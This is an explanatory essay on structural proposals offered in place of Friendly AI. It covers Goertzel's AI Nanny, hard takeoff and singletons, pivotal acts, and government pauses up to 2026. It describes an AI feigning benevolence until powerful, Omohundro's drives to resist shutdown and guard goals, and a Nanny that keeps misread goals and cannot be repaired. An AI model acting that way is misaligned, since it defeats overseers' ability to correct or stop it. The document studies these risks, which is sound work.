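# Structural safety proposals for AGI offered in place of Friendly AI

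## Friendly AI and the AGI builders who looked for another way

Friendly AI is Eliezer Yudkowsky's term for advanced artificial intelligence that acts for the benefit of humans and keeps doing so as it improves itself. He set out the idea in 2001 at the Singularity Institute, a small non-profit that developed around his programme and was renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. He thought researchers had to solve the problem of a machine's goals before anyone built a superintelligence, a mind far more capable than humans in nearly every field.

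Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine able to handle the range of intellectual tasks that people can. Around 2010 to 2013, several people trying to build it, above all Ben Goertzel, argued that they could manage its risks without first proving its goals safe. Their alternatives, called "structural proposals" here, rely on how people arrange AI systems, projects and institutions, such as how many AGIs exist or who gets to inspect them.

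### What Yudkowsky meant by Friendly AI

The fullest early statement of Friendly AI is Yudkowsky's nearly book-length *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001). He applied the term to any AI that can make real-world plans in pursuit of goals, and to whatever might come after it, however capable. This scope rules out safeguards that work only while the machine is fairly stupid or believes something false, because they will fail in the long run. Yudkowsky also advised designers to assume that nobody could restrain such a machine by force, so its safety would have to depend on its goals.

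He divided the work into content, acquisition and structure. Content is the knowledge behind a correct decision in a particular case, acquisition is the ability to learn that knowledge, and structure is whatever makes the AI want to learn it. He thought only structure was a problem unique to Friendly AI. Programmers will get some of the content wrong, so the AI should treat its current idea of friendliness as a guess about what its makers meant and welcome their corrections, which a long list of prohibitions would not make it do.

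Yudkowsky's first working model of Friendliness content was respect for individual volition, under which the AI would prevent involuntary harm and try to fulfil people's requests. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) changed the target to, roughly, what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be.

*Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a 2010 Institute paper by Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, defines Friendly AI as AI with benevolent motivations that are "reliably stable under self-improvement". They illustrated this stability with the example of Gandhi, who would probably refuse a pill that he knew would make him want to kill people, because he doesn't want to kill people now. An AI that can foresee the effects of rewriting itself should protect its present goals in the same way. It would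 protect wrong goals too, so the designers have to choose well at the start. Yudkowsky and colleagues also warned that an unsafe AI might imitate benevolence until it was powerful enough to stop pretending.

### Intelligence explosion, hard takeoff and singleton

The urgency came from an argument that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1965. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpasses people at every intellectual activity could design better machines than people can, and those could design still better ones. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make. He attached a condition, quoted in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, that the machine be "docile enough" to tell us how to keep it under control. Friendly AI is an attempt to meet something like that condition.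 The Singularity is the broader name for the rapid transformation these authors expected once machines exceeded human intelligence.

Yudkowsky and colleagues expected the intelligence explosion to be fast, though they admitted that its rate was hard to estimate. Each improvement makes AIs better at finding the next one, but returns may diminish because the easiest improvements are found first. If software is the bottleneck, as most of the field then believed, there may be enough spare hardware to run many fast copies of the right program by the time someone writes it. They added that humans, the first species able to produce a technological civilization, may also be the dumbest species able to do so, which gives little reason to expect progress to stall near our level. These arguments are reasons to suspect a fast explosion more than evidence about any actual system.

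A hard takeoff is a jump from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence before anyone else can respond. In his 2001 glossary, Yudkowsky put the time at days or hours. He considered a hard takeoff the most likely course of events, and the right one to design for even if it was unlikely. He pointed out that a cautious revenue forecast for a toll bridge assumes half the expected traffic, while a cautious engineer assumes ten times the expected traffic, most of it fifteen-ton trucks. The Friendly AI designer should think like the engineer. On that assumption, the designers cannot unplug the first version and try again, and neither the world economy nor the existing balance of power will hold the machine back. They must therefore make no unrecoverable error on the way to superhuman intelligence.

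Improving hardware gave Yudkowsky another reason to want Friendly AI early. More computing power makes AI easier to build, since brute-force methods can then replace insight, but it doesn't obviously make AI easier to build *safely*, which takes understanding. A dangerous project therefore requires less skill as time passes, and he wrote that with vast computing power, any good hacker might manage it. He concluded that Friendly AI should arrive shortly after AI of any kind became feasible, and he saw no safety in putting off the research.

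The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defined the remaining term, singleton, as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can fend off any threat to its own supremacy, internal or external, and can effectively control the major features of its domain. A democratic world republic could qualify, and so could a dictatorship or a sufficiently powerful machine. Bostrom saw an attraction in the idea because a singleton could stop arms races and solve other coordination problems that a world of many independent powers may be unable to solve. The danger is that if the singleton goes bad, the whole civilization does too, because it has no neighbours to overtake it, intervene or take in its emigrants, as a badly run country does.

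Hard takeoff and singleton are separate ideas, but a hard takeoff makes a singleton much easier to reach. If one machine gets far ahead within days, it may be able to stop everyone else from catching up. Yudkowsky accepted that the first self-improving superhuman AI would potentially have nearly absolute physical power, and he proposed to make sure it had the right goals.

### The people on each side

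Goertzel was chairman of the AGI company Novamente and founder of the AGI conference series. His main technical project in these years was OpenCog, an open-source framework for building AGI. Joel Pitt, also at Novamente, worked on it with him, and the two set out their position most fully in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (2012). Bill Hibbard, author of the 2002 book *Superintelligent Machines*, had argued carefully that governments should regulate AGI with friendliness in mind, but Goertzel and Pitt had little faith in that approach.

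Stephen Omohundro doesn't fit neatly into either camp, and both relied on his account of AI drives. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI of any design will tend to improve itself, guard its goals, protect itself and acquire resources unless its builders explicitly counteract these drives. They arise because such steps help with almost any goal. In his *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro gave the example that even a chess-playing robot would resist being switched off, because it could not play chess while off.

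Besides Yudkowsky, the main people speaking for the Singularity Institute were Luke Muehlhauser, its executive director by January 2012, and Anna Salamon, who co-wrote the 2010 paper. Michael Anissimov, who had written a 2009 conference paper with Salamon and others on forecasting AI, belonged to the same circle.

The two groups knew each other well. Goertzel, then chief technology officer of the company Webmind, wrote an endorsement for the front of *Creating Friendly AI*, calling it the most intelligent writing about AI he had read in years. The Institute later co-founded OpenCog, the project that Goertzel and Pitt used to illustrate their alternative, and was a partner in it for a time. By 2012, they reported, the Institute had come to prefer closed development.

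The two sides still agreed on a good deal after the split. *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012) opens with Muehlhauser's list of the views he shared with Goertzel. Both men thought AGI likely within the century, expected it to transform the world completely after either a slow or a hard takeoff, and agreed that a good result would take careful effort. Neither expected people to halt technological progress voluntarily.

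Goertzel and Muehlhauser had a more basic disagreement about whether we can infer anything about a machine's goals from its intelligence. Goertzel's working definition of intelligence was the ability to achieve complex goals in complex environments, whatever the goals. Yet he felt that a machine bent on reshaping every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse would have a stupid goal, somehow out of harmony with the cosmos. Muehlhauser replied that the goal is stupid only by the standards of someone with other goals. If Goertzel were right, greater intelligence might itself lead a machine to sensible aims, and there would be less need to fix those aims in advance. But he offered this as an intuition, and Muehlhauser's reply seems correct as far as the definition goes, since it doesn't exclude goals for being stupid.

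### Why Goertzel and Pitt gave up on a guarantee

Goertzel had doubted Friendly AI for ten years by then. In a May 2002 essay on the morality of AI (Goertzel, 2002), he accepted that a hard takeoff was plausible, though nobody could estimate its speed and unforeseen limits might stop it. He objected to Yudkowsky's design, which put friendliness to humans at the top of the AI's goals and derived everything else from it. Goertzel believed that minds naturally put abstract concepts at the top and concrete ones below, and friendliness to one particular species is rather concrete. He therefore predicted that a machine that rewrote itself many times would drift back towards the natural arrangement and overturn its makers' hierarchy. He expected values that suited a non-human mind to last longer.

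The strength of that objection depends on a theory of mind that Goertzel acknowledged was a hypothesis. He also said that no existing framework could determine how likely failure was. Yudkowsky apparently thought it fairly unlikely under his design, while Goertzel thought it extremely likely.

The 2012 paper makes a stronger case because it does not lean on Goertzel's own model of the mind. Goertzel and Pitt took up the possibility, which Yudkowsky had discussed in 2006, of AGI designs that are "provably Friendly", either by mathematics or by very tight verbal argument. They saw three obstacles, which they called "possibly insurmountable":

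- The mathematics is missing. A proof of this sort would probably require dramatic advances in several branches of the subject.
- "Friendly" resists formal definition. A proof needs a precise statement of the thing to prove, and moral philosophers have tried for a long time to formalize human morality without success.
- A proof may need a model of the physical world. It is unclear whether anyone could prove friendliness for every possible environment, and if the proof depends on the actual one, someone has to formalize that too, with all its complexity and without a complete, consistent theory of physics.

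More basically, they found it implausible that anyone could be certain how beings massively more intelligent than humans would behave.

The Institute already had a partial answer. In 2010, Yudkowsky and colleagues conceded that nobody can guarantee the outcome of an AI's dealings with the world, but they argued that designers might be able to guarantee what the AI is *trying* to do. You can't learn whether Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, will beat Garry Kasparov by inspecting it, but you might learn that it searches for winning positions. Because code runs on an almost perfectly deterministic chip, strong guarantees of that kind might hold even while a program rewrites itself.

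This considerably weakens the point about physics, since a proof about motives needn't predict events, but it doesn't remove the difficulty. A chess program represents the whole position, whereas a machine can't fully represent human beings, so a proof that it aims at human benefit still needs some account of how its internal symbols match the people outside. On the other two points, the Institute was closer to its critics than the quarrel suggests. Yudkowsky and colleagues called human values extremely complicated and thought an AI might have to learn them by watching people and asking questions. The mathematics they could point to consisted of theoretical toy systems that they hoped to extend step by step. Goertzel and Pitt had shown that a proof was a long way off in 2012, but not that it was impossible, and they said they would love to be proven wrong.

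Hugo de Garis, an AI researcher, thought a vastly superior mind was extremely unlikely to care about humans. Mark Waser thought friendliness was almost inevitable because he believed greater intelligence brings greater cooperation. Goertzel and Pitt took a middle position. They had given up on a guarantee and aimed instead to make new AGI systems "significantly more likely than not" to be Friendly. They also said that nobody could quantify how much their methods would help.

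Goertzel and Pitt set a modest target for a risk that they themselves called existential. A 70 percent chance of success would presumably meet it, leaving a 30 percent chance of an AGI that isn't Friendly. Yudkowsky had asked for far more in 2001. He wanted designers to "oversolve" the problem and win with plenty of margin, because he argued that anyone who expects to win narrowly will probably lose. Even so, he wrote that the risk could not be eliminated. Goertzel and Pitt would answer that a high standard is of little use if nobody can meet it before AGI arrives.

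This search for better odds produced several structural proposals. The AI Nanny would be a machine mildly smarter than humans that polices dangerous technology for a fixed period and then gives up power. Other proposals call for open-source development of AGI and for mutual transparency, including sousveillance, in which ordinary people can observe those who hold power as well as be observed. Another would create a community of AGIs whose members correct any that goes astray. A further proposal would tie AGI closely to the global brain, the information-processing system formed by humans, computers and networks. Goertzel and Pitt included several of these ideas in their list of nine ways. Critics argue that such schemes need Friendly AI anyway.

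## The AI Nanny, a machine built to delay superintelligence

Goertzel's best-known alternative to Friendly AI was a machine that would stop people from building anything much smarter than itself. He described something similar years before he recommended it, in *Encouraging a Positive Transcension* (Goertzel, 2004), which set out two options for a world that would soon contain powerful AI. "AI Buddha" would repeatedly rewrite itself into a vast superintelligence, guided by a principle of maximizing happiness, growth and choice. "AI Big Brother" would be a dictator with stability as a main goal, and would keep the peace and prevent humans from creating dangerously advanced technology. Goertzel tentatively preferred AI Buddha at the time.

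Seven years later, in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, published in the online H+ Magazine, Goertzel (2011) moved a good way towards Big Brother, though only for a limited time. He wrote that he hated bosses and that the idea irritated him. But he compared the Nanny to government, which he also considered odious but necessary, given what people are like.

Goertzel found none of the alternatives convincing. He thought a Friendly AI of Yudkowsky's kind would be the best of both worlds, but nobody knew how to build one. The futurist Ray Kurzweil had proposed giving up only selected dangerous technologies, and Goertzel doubted that anyone could enforce this without an AI Nanny, because regulators are slow and the technology keeps getting cheaper. He asked readers to imagine a few hundred brilliant, disaffected young scientists teaming up with terrorists, and then to imagine the same alliance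 a couple of decades later. He proposed a "mildly superhuman" machine that would temporarily protect people from one another and from their technology while they worked out how to create a good Singularity.

### The design and its seven goals

Goertzel described a general class of machines and expected any real one to differ in the details. Its general intelligence would be somewhat above ours, perhaps as far above humans as humans are above apes. It would be connected to powerful surveillance systems across the world, online and in physical space. It would control a huge force of robots and be linked to robot factories, self-driving cars and the automation systems of homes and other buildings. It would have an explicit set of goals and choose the actions it calculated would best achieve them.

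Its makers would program in seven goals:

1. A strong inhibition against modifying its preprogrammed goals.
2. A strong inhibition against rapidly modifying its general intelligence.
3. A mandate to hand the world over to a smarter AI within 200 years.
4. A mandate to help abolish disease, involuntary death and the practical scarcity of common resources such as food, water, housing and computers.
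5. A mandate to stop anyone from developing technologies that could keep it from achieving its other goals.
6. A strong inhibition against actions with results that a strong majority of humans would oppose, if they knew about the actions in advance.
7. A mandate to be open-minded when intelligent, thoughtful humans suggest that it may be misinterpreting its original goals.

The proposal relies mainly on limiting the Nanny's self-improvement. Goertzel hoped to avoid Yudkowsky's problem of keeping goals stable under self-improvement by building a machine that mostly stays as it is. This means the Nanny can't make itself dramatically more intelligent, which he was willing to accept for a limited period.

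The gap Goertzel had in mind is larger than "mildly" suggests. It is comparable to the gap between humans and apes. Humans decide whether apes keep their forests, and no ape understands a human plan well enough to object to it. Goertzel's proposal needs a gap of roughly this size so that nobody can outwit the Nanny. But the same gap weakens the open-mindedness goal, which relies on humans to notice when the machine has misread its instructions and explain the mistake to it.

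Some of the Nanny's goals also conflict. It must prevent technologies that threaten its ability to carry out its goals, and a more intelligent AI is such a technology. But it must also hand the world over to a more intelligent AI, which somebody must therefore build under its supervision. Goertzel didn't explain how the Nanny would tell the legitimate successor from a dangerous rival. He also didn't rank the seven goals, so it isn't clear which takes priority when two conflict.

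### Three versions and three ways to retire it

A few months after the essay, Goertzel used the Nanny for a different purpose in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*. He was responding to an argument by the philosopher David Chalmers, who restated it in *The Singularity*, his reply to critics. Chalmers expected human-level AI within centuries, then AI above the human level, and then AI as far beyond the smartest humans as humans are beyond a mouse. He argued that each step would follow unless a "defeater" prevented it. Some defeaters are situational, such as a catastrophe or a shortage of resources. Others are motivational, where whoever could build the next machine loses interest or decides not to. Chalmers thought that if no Singularity happened in the next few centuries, a motivational defeater would be the most likely reason.

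Goertzel (2012), in *Should humanity build a global AI nanny to delay the singularity*, offered the Nanny as one plausible way the Singularity might be delayed. As AI, nanotechnology and synthetic biology grow more destructive, people may come to want a machine that protects them. This is partly a prediction, whereas the earlier essay was closer to advice. He also broadened the design, so that the Nanny could either delay the Singularity until people understood how to bring it about well or prevent it permanently.

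Goertzel and Pitt gave a shorter account of an "AGI Nanny" in the same year. They wanted the ethics of AGI to advance in step with the software, and saw a Nanny as one possible way to hold the software back. It would have at least human-level intelligence, a great deal of power to watch and police the world, and "no taste for radical self-modification or reproduction". It would leave most science alone but forcibly prevent premature work on highly advanced AGI, molecular nanotechnology or radical brain enhancement. It would give up control once people understood AGI architecture and ethics well enough, rather than after a set term of 200 years.

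These differences matter most when the Nanny is due to retire. A fixed date is easy to specify, but humanity may not be ready when it arrives. Making the handover wait until humanity understands enough is more sensible in principle but much harder to define, and somebody has to judge when that point has been reached. If the Nanny is the judge, it decides how long its own rule lasts. If humans are the judges, they need a way to make a far more powerful machine accept their verdict, and Goertzel and Pitt didn't describe one. A permanent Nanny avoids this problem by giving up the aim of the original proposal.

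### What the argument needs

Goertzel based his case for the AI Nanny on five premises. He described the first four as empirical and considered each likely but not certain. The fifth is a judgement about what is desirable.

1. *It is impracticable to halt the exponential advance of technology.* If people can in fact halt or slow it, they can buy time directly and have no need of a Nanny.
2. *As technology advances, individuals and groups can do more and more damage with less and less intelligence and resources.* If this is wrong, the danger stays within a few large, conspicuous projects, and nobody needs to watch the whole population.
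3. *Humans will increasingly lack the ability to monitor technology worldwide and forestall disasters.* If they keep that ability, human agencies with good tools can do the guarding.
4. *A Nanny is significantly easier to create than a technology with a predictably high chance of launching a positive Singularity.* If it isn't easier, the Nanny is a detour, and the effort should go straight into something like Friendly AI.
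5. *A permanent or very long constraint on new technologies is undesirable.* Someone who rejects this can keep the Nanny indefinitely and needn't run the risk of a handover.

When critics told Goertzel that the surveillance would be too hard to build, he answered that surveillance technology was advancing very fast anyway, and he cited David Brin's argument in *The Transparent Society* that everyone will soon be able to see what everyone else is doing. If Brin is right, human monitoring is about to get much better, which makes the third premise harder to defend. Goertzel could still say that a human agency with a billion camera feeds may not recognize a dangerous experiment in any of them. That seems fair, but it makes the Nanny's value depend more on judgement than on cameras.

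Goertzel's claim that technology cannot be halted is in similar tension with his hope that governments would agree to install a Nanny. He expected international cooperation to come more easily once leaders saw how profound the risks were. But leaders frightened enough to give a machine control of the world might also be frightened enough to restrict AGI research themselves. To keep both claims, he has to say that governments could agree on restraint but could not enforce it without a machine. He believed something close to this, since he thought regulators were too slow and unsophisticated to keep up.

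The fifth premise is also harder to reconcile with a 200-year term than Goertzel acknowledged, because most people would consider two centuries a very long constraint. He said he had picked the number somewhat arbitrarily, for convenience of discussion, so the premise may count against that number without undermining the scheme.

Even if all five premises hold, they don't quite establish that trying to build a Nanny is probably a good idea. That conclusion also requires the Nanny to be less dangerous than the situation it replaces. Goertzel acknowledged that the question was whether the project was better than the alternatives, not whether it was absolutely safe, but he gave no premise that settles the comparison. A Nanny that goes wrong would have worldwide surveillance and an army of robots from its first day, which is more than most other failures would start with.

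### Who would install it

A working Nanny would be a temporary form of what Bostrom called a singleton. Critics told Goertzel that setting one up would require a world government, and he more or less agreed. He thought it could conceivably happen in two ways. The most powerful governments could cooperate more closely than they ever had, or some party could build the machine and switch it on without permission. He also observed that the world was moving, if unevenly, towards greater unity.

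This shows how a Nanny might come to power, but not that anyone would have the right to put it there. Goertzel and Pitt asked how the machine could come to power ethically and left the question open. The majority-opposition goal doesn't help much, because it restrains the Nanny's own actions, not its makers' earlier decision to install it. If most people on Earth strongly object to a machine ruler, a group that switches it on anyway does what it forbids the machine to do. The goal might even require the machine to stop governing before it does anything else.

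The next objection was that the builders might secretly add an override so that the Nanny obeys only them. Goertzel answered that they would have good reason not to, because if others suspected an override, some of them would probably capture and torture the developers to get the password. He also argued that an open, international and democratic development process would make a secret override less likely.

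The torture argument is weak. People could suspect the developers whether or not an override exists, so honest developers would face the same danger as dishonest ones. Once the Nanny is running, anyone who holds the password also has a planet-wide police force for protection, so the deterrent stops working at about the time the override becomes most valuable. An open process is a much better safeguard, since outsiders who can read the code have some chance of finding a back door. But openness is possible only if the Nanny is built cooperatively, because a party that installs it without permission can hardly invite the world to inspect it first.

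### Whether it would arrive in time

Goertzel thought a Nanny was possible within a couple of decades if people made a serious effort, and he cited the Manhattan Project as an example of what a frightened country can do. He split the objection that the research is too hard into two parts. The first is that AGI itself is hard. He answered this with a survey from the AGI-09 conference, in which a fair share of the experts thought human-level AGI possible within a few decades. The second is that turning an AGI into a Nanny is hard, which he said depends on the architecture. OpenCog, his own project, keeps explicit statements of its goals, so its designers could write the Nanny's goals in. An AGI copied closely from the human brain might be much harder to convert if its designers had only a weak understanding of how it represented things.

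Goertzel expected AGI to arrive by the first path, which was the one he was working on, but so far the field has taken another. The large neural networks that came to dominate AI get their behaviour from training, and their designers can't directly edit a list of seven goals. By his own reasoning, this makes the Nanny harder to build than he expected in 2011.

Chalmers found the proposal very interesting but raised a worry about timing that he thought Goertzel had missed. A Nanny is certainly much harder to build than an ordinary AI of the same intelligence, because it also has to do the nannying. So by the time someone finishes a Nanny at intelligence level *n*, someone else will probably have an ordinary AI at level *n* + 1, and the Nanny will already be obsolete. An enormous joint project with far more resources than any rival might stay ahead, but Chalmers doubted that the coordination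 was feasible. A single breakaway team could also leave the world worse off than if nobody had tried. He still thought the idea deserved serious consideration.

Goertzel's fourth premise is that a Nanny is easier to build than a technology that reliably produces a good Singularity. Chalmers argues that it's harder to build than a plain AGI with no safeguards. Both claims are probably true, since they compare the Nanny with different things. But the Nanny has to be built before the plain AGI, so Chalmers's comparison is the one that matters for timing.

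Goertzel and Pitt acknowledged that it was unclear whether an AGI Nanny would be easier to create than an AGI that improves itself dramatically and unpredictably. They imagined one team building a Nanny and another hurrying towards the Singularity, each with its own modified copy of the OpenCog code. The open-source project would then be helping both teams.

Goertzel did address rivals who appear after the launch. When asked how the Nanny would recognize a new technology smarter than itself, he told his critics to picture a highly intelligent person supervising the creative projects of a room full of chimps. This comparison is persuasive as long as the Nanny is already in charge and nothing close to its intelligence exists elsewhere, but it doesn't address the years before that.

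### Mistakes that nobody can undo

Before the essay came out, Michael Anissimov, of the Singularity Institute circle, challenged Goertzel's confidence that he could design a Nanny that would function properly. Goertzel replied that a Nanny would probably require less understanding than a full Friendly AI. The exchange took place in an interview Goertzel did with Anissimov for H+ Magazine in April 2011, one of a series of dialogues he conducted by email and then edited. *Between Ape and Artilect* (Goertzel, 2013) reprints it.

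Goertzel may well have been right that a Nanny would be easier to build than Friendly AI, but it could still be beyond anyone's ability. To be sure of building a Nanny that works, he needed evidence about Nannies, and the comparison with Friendly AI provided none. Muehlhauser and Salamon later went further and argued that a safe Nanny would need most or all of the same solutions as Friendly AI.

By September, Goertzel was more guarded. Critics had asked how anyone could specify the goals precisely, and what would happen if the Nanny came to interpret vague ones in ways its makers never intended. He called this a tough problem without a perfect solution. The open-mindedness goal was his partial remedy, but he admitted that the Nanny might misinterpret that goal too, and then closed-mindedly keep misinterpreting the rest. He thought people should get a feel for the machine before giving it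 too much power. That is good advice, though it would be hard to test on a small scale how the machine would govern a planet.

Others asked why the Nanny would keep its goals when it could make itself an all-powerful dictator. Goertzel replied that the corrupting effect of power is a fact about human psychology and needn't apply to a machine with a different architecture. That answers the fear that the machine would turn greedy, but Omohundro's basic AI drives are a more serious objection because they don't depend on greed. Goertzel dismissed them as mainly evolutionary arguments that apply to an AI competing with rough equals for survival, while the Nanny would have no equals. But Omohundro's chess-playing robot would resist being switched off even though it has no competitors either. Goertzel also gave the Nanny a mandate to block threats to its goals, which is already something like a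 drive to protect itself.

That makes the next objection more serious. Goertzel replied only "Oops" to the concern that someone might discover a fatal flaw in the whole approach shortly after the launch, when it would be too late to undo the mistake.

Goertzel had no answer to this objection, the most serious of the practical ones, and he deserves some credit for not pretending otherwise. He could have mentioned two features of the design that might help. If the Nanny misreads a goal, thoughtful humans can point this out, and it has a mandate to listen. If the flaw is leading it towards something that most people would hate, the majority-opposition goal should hold it back. Neither feature helps if the flaw is in those two goals, or if the Nanny is correctly reading original goals that are simply wrong. In the latter case, the inhibition against changing its goals, which Goertzel included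 for safety, stops anyone from repairing it.

He was much more relaxed about what happens when the term ends. Asked what comes after the 200 years, he said that he had no idea and that this was "the whole point", because two centuries of protected research would teach people far more than anyone knew in 2011. If the hard problems were still unsolved, people could launch the Nanny again for another couple of hundred years, perhaps with a more sophisticated condition for ceding control. This reply is reasonable but incomplete, because the machine has a mandate to hand over to a more intelligent AI by the deadline, whether or not a safe one exists. A relaunch would need either an exception to that mandate or a gap between one Nanny and the next.

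Critics also raised the opposite case, in which someone learns to build a Friendly superintelligence after 20 years and everyone has to wait another 180. Goertzel accepted this and recommended patience, since the Nanny would keep people alive and comfortable in the meantime. He didn't need to concede the full wait, because he had written that the Nanny must cede control *within* 200 years. That would allow an early handover if the machine could recognize that the time had come, though this again raises the problem of who decides.

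### Later guardian machines

Other writers kept the idea of one AI that stops others from being built but changed the parts they found least plausible. Alexey Turchin, in *Narrow AI Nanny* (2018), objected that Goertzel's machine would be superintelligent and therefore hard to control. He proposed a worldwide surveillance and policing system that runs on narrow AI, which performs particular tasks and lacks general intelligence. The intelligence services of a nuclear superpower would use narrow AI first to gain a decisive advantage over other countries, and then to find and stop anyone trying to create an unauthorized AGI.

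Turchin's version has no general intelligence with which to reinterpret its instructions, so there is largely no need to fear that it will misread its goals, but there is reason to fear the people in charge of it. Goertzel's critics worried that the makers would have a hidden override, whereas Turchin's version is openly designed for human control. The design also has no built-in end point, so the agency running the system would have to give up power voluntarily.

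Turchin, David Denkenberger and Brian Patrick Green returned to the subject in *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem* (2019). A local solution makes one particular AI safe, and a global solution ensures that no AI anywhere on Earth is dangerous. Their classification of global solutions included several forms of AI Nanny. They defined the Nanny as a global control system that doesn't improve itself and can prevent the creation of dangerous AIs. Unlike Goertzel's definition, theirs didn't include abolishing disease and scarcity or a date for the Nanny to leave.

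Yudkowsky, who had argued for Friendly AI, eventually reached an idea similar to the Nanny. In *AGI Ruin* (2022) he wrote that the first people with a controllable AGI would have to use it for a "pivotal act", some large task that prevents anyone else from building an AGI that destroys the world. He gave the example of destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips that run AI, to show roughly how much power the task would take, not as an actual plan.

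A pivotal act would gain time, as the Nanny would, and it raises the same question about who has the right to do it. But Goertzel's Nanny governs for up to two centuries and must interpret its goals correctly in countless situations that its makers never foresaw. A machine that performs a pivotal act does one job and can then stop, so there is much less for it to misinterpret and no handover to negotiate. People would still have to live with the results, and a badly chosen act might be as hard to undo as a badly designed Nanny. Yudkowsky thought the machine's makers would still have to get its goals right, because any AI strong enough to do the job would be strong enough to kill everyone if they got them wrong.

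## Delay by governments, the option the builders ruled out

Goertzel's case for the AI Nanny depended on his belief that governments could not hold AGI back by themselves. Goertzel and Pitt gave the fullest argument that a ban would fail. Their argument was a forecast, and enough has happened since 2012 to check most of it.

### The "AGI Sputnik" argument

Goertzel and Pitt expected government attempts to ban AGI research to fail, whether made before or after an "AGI Sputnik" moment. Such a moment, named after the Soviet satellite that shocked Americans in 1957, is a technical achievement that convinces the public and policy makers that useful human-level AGI could arrive in the short to medium term.

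Before that moment, AGI is hard to separate from AI that people already want. Search engines, trading systems and military planning software all use techniques that might lead to AGI, and Goertzel and Pitt could not imagine the US government forcing people back from Google to the AltaVista of 1997. A law against AGI alone would need a test to distinguish it from narrow AI. A dozen AGI experts had recently held a workshop to devise such tests but reached no definitive conclusion. Enforcement also looked hopeless, because a hedge-fund programmer could quietly replace the approved statistical code with something cleverer. If one country did slow down, others would probably speed up to profit.

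Once a Sputnik moment has shown everyone what AGI is worth, some countries might ban it, but others would press on and gain an advantage during the negotiations. Goertzel and Pitt pointed out that states struggle to agree even about nuclear weapons and pollution. A secret AGI project would also be much harder to find than a nuclear test, which has physical effects that other countries can detect from a distance. Goertzel and Pitt thought a treaty might still come about if the Sputnik moment proved largely illusory and progress then stalled, which would give negotiators time to catch up.

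Goertzel and Pitt also thought a failed ban could be far riskier than no ban. If rogue states systematically broke it, AGI would arrive somewhat later, but perhaps from builders who cared less about ethics. How bad that is depends on how well the careful builders would have done. Goertzel and Pitt believed careful work could make a good outcome more likely than not, so stopping it would be a serious loss. Yudkowsky now thinks nobody knows how to build a superintelligence safely. On his view, who builds it hardly matters, and even a ban that some states break gains some useful time.

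Their historical evidence was thinner. They struggled to find a good example of advanced economies slowing a technology that was vaguely defined, profitable in many industries and dangerous only in theory. Nuclear power came closest, but they set it aside because its economic benefit is relatively modest, it belongs to one industry, a law can define it clearly and its risks are immediate. The distinction is fair, but it means their forecast weakens if AGI development comes to resemble nuclear power, with a few large firms, a workable legal definition and dangers that officials can see.

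Others in the same circles had more faith in governments. In his Singularity Summit talk *Waiting for the Great Leap…Forward?*, the sociologist James Hughes (2007) pointed to the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, under which some 40 countries restrict trade in supercomputers and certain software. He wanted AI researchers to start talking to the people who write such rules. But he thought an international police force that hunted for rogue AI would probably need AI of its own, and that people might not be able to control one strong enough for the job.

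### Calls for a pause or a ban

OpenAI's release of the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 was probably the AGI Sputnik, if any single event was. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, calling for the kind of halt that Goertzel and Pitt thought impracticable. The signatories asked every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not act quickly. The companies did not pause, and no government imposed a moratorium.

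Yudkowsky thought the letter asked for too little. In *Time* magazine that month, he called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, with a limit on computing power that would fall as algorithms improved. He wrote that states should be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute organized a much shorter statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the neural networks behind current AI.

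In 2012, Muehlhauser of the Singularity Institute shared Goertzel's doubt that people would halt progress voluntarily. The institute, since renamed MIRI, now campaigns for an international halt, and its researchers published a draft treaty in November 2025.

### What governments have done

No government is known to have halted the training of the most capable AI models, so the central prediction has held. But governments have interfered with AI more than Goertzel and Pitt expected, most dramatically in the United States in June 2026.

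On June 2 President Trump issued an executive order that asked companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release, according to Cameron's *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (2026). Ten days later the government barred all foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the ban covered even its foreign employees, so the company had to switch the models off for every customer. Anthropic understood that officials were worried about what it considered a minor way around Fable's safeguards. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026).

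Goertzel and Pitt had called the prospect of a modern government curbing existing AI "remote and absurd". Here a government forced Anthropic to withdraw a commercial model that, by the company's account, it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. But the ban lasted less than three weeks and left Anthropic's other models on sale. It also applied only to access, so Anthropic could go on training its next model. The episode is good evidence that a state can pull a frontier model quickly, but much weaker evidence that it could halt a whole field for years.

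Officials soon intervened again. On June 26 OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and it got the go-ahead for a broad launch in July. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, and *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, both describe the result as licensing in all but name, though the two think tanks have quite different politics. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reports that a White House official denied to CNBC that the government approves releases.

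The system has a weak legal basis. Trump's order expressly ruled out mandatory licensing, and a writer at Just Security argued that the administration would have needed existing statutory authority or a new law to impose it. By mid-October, the administration had still not published its framework for reviewing models (Conner 2026, *The Many Open Questions*).

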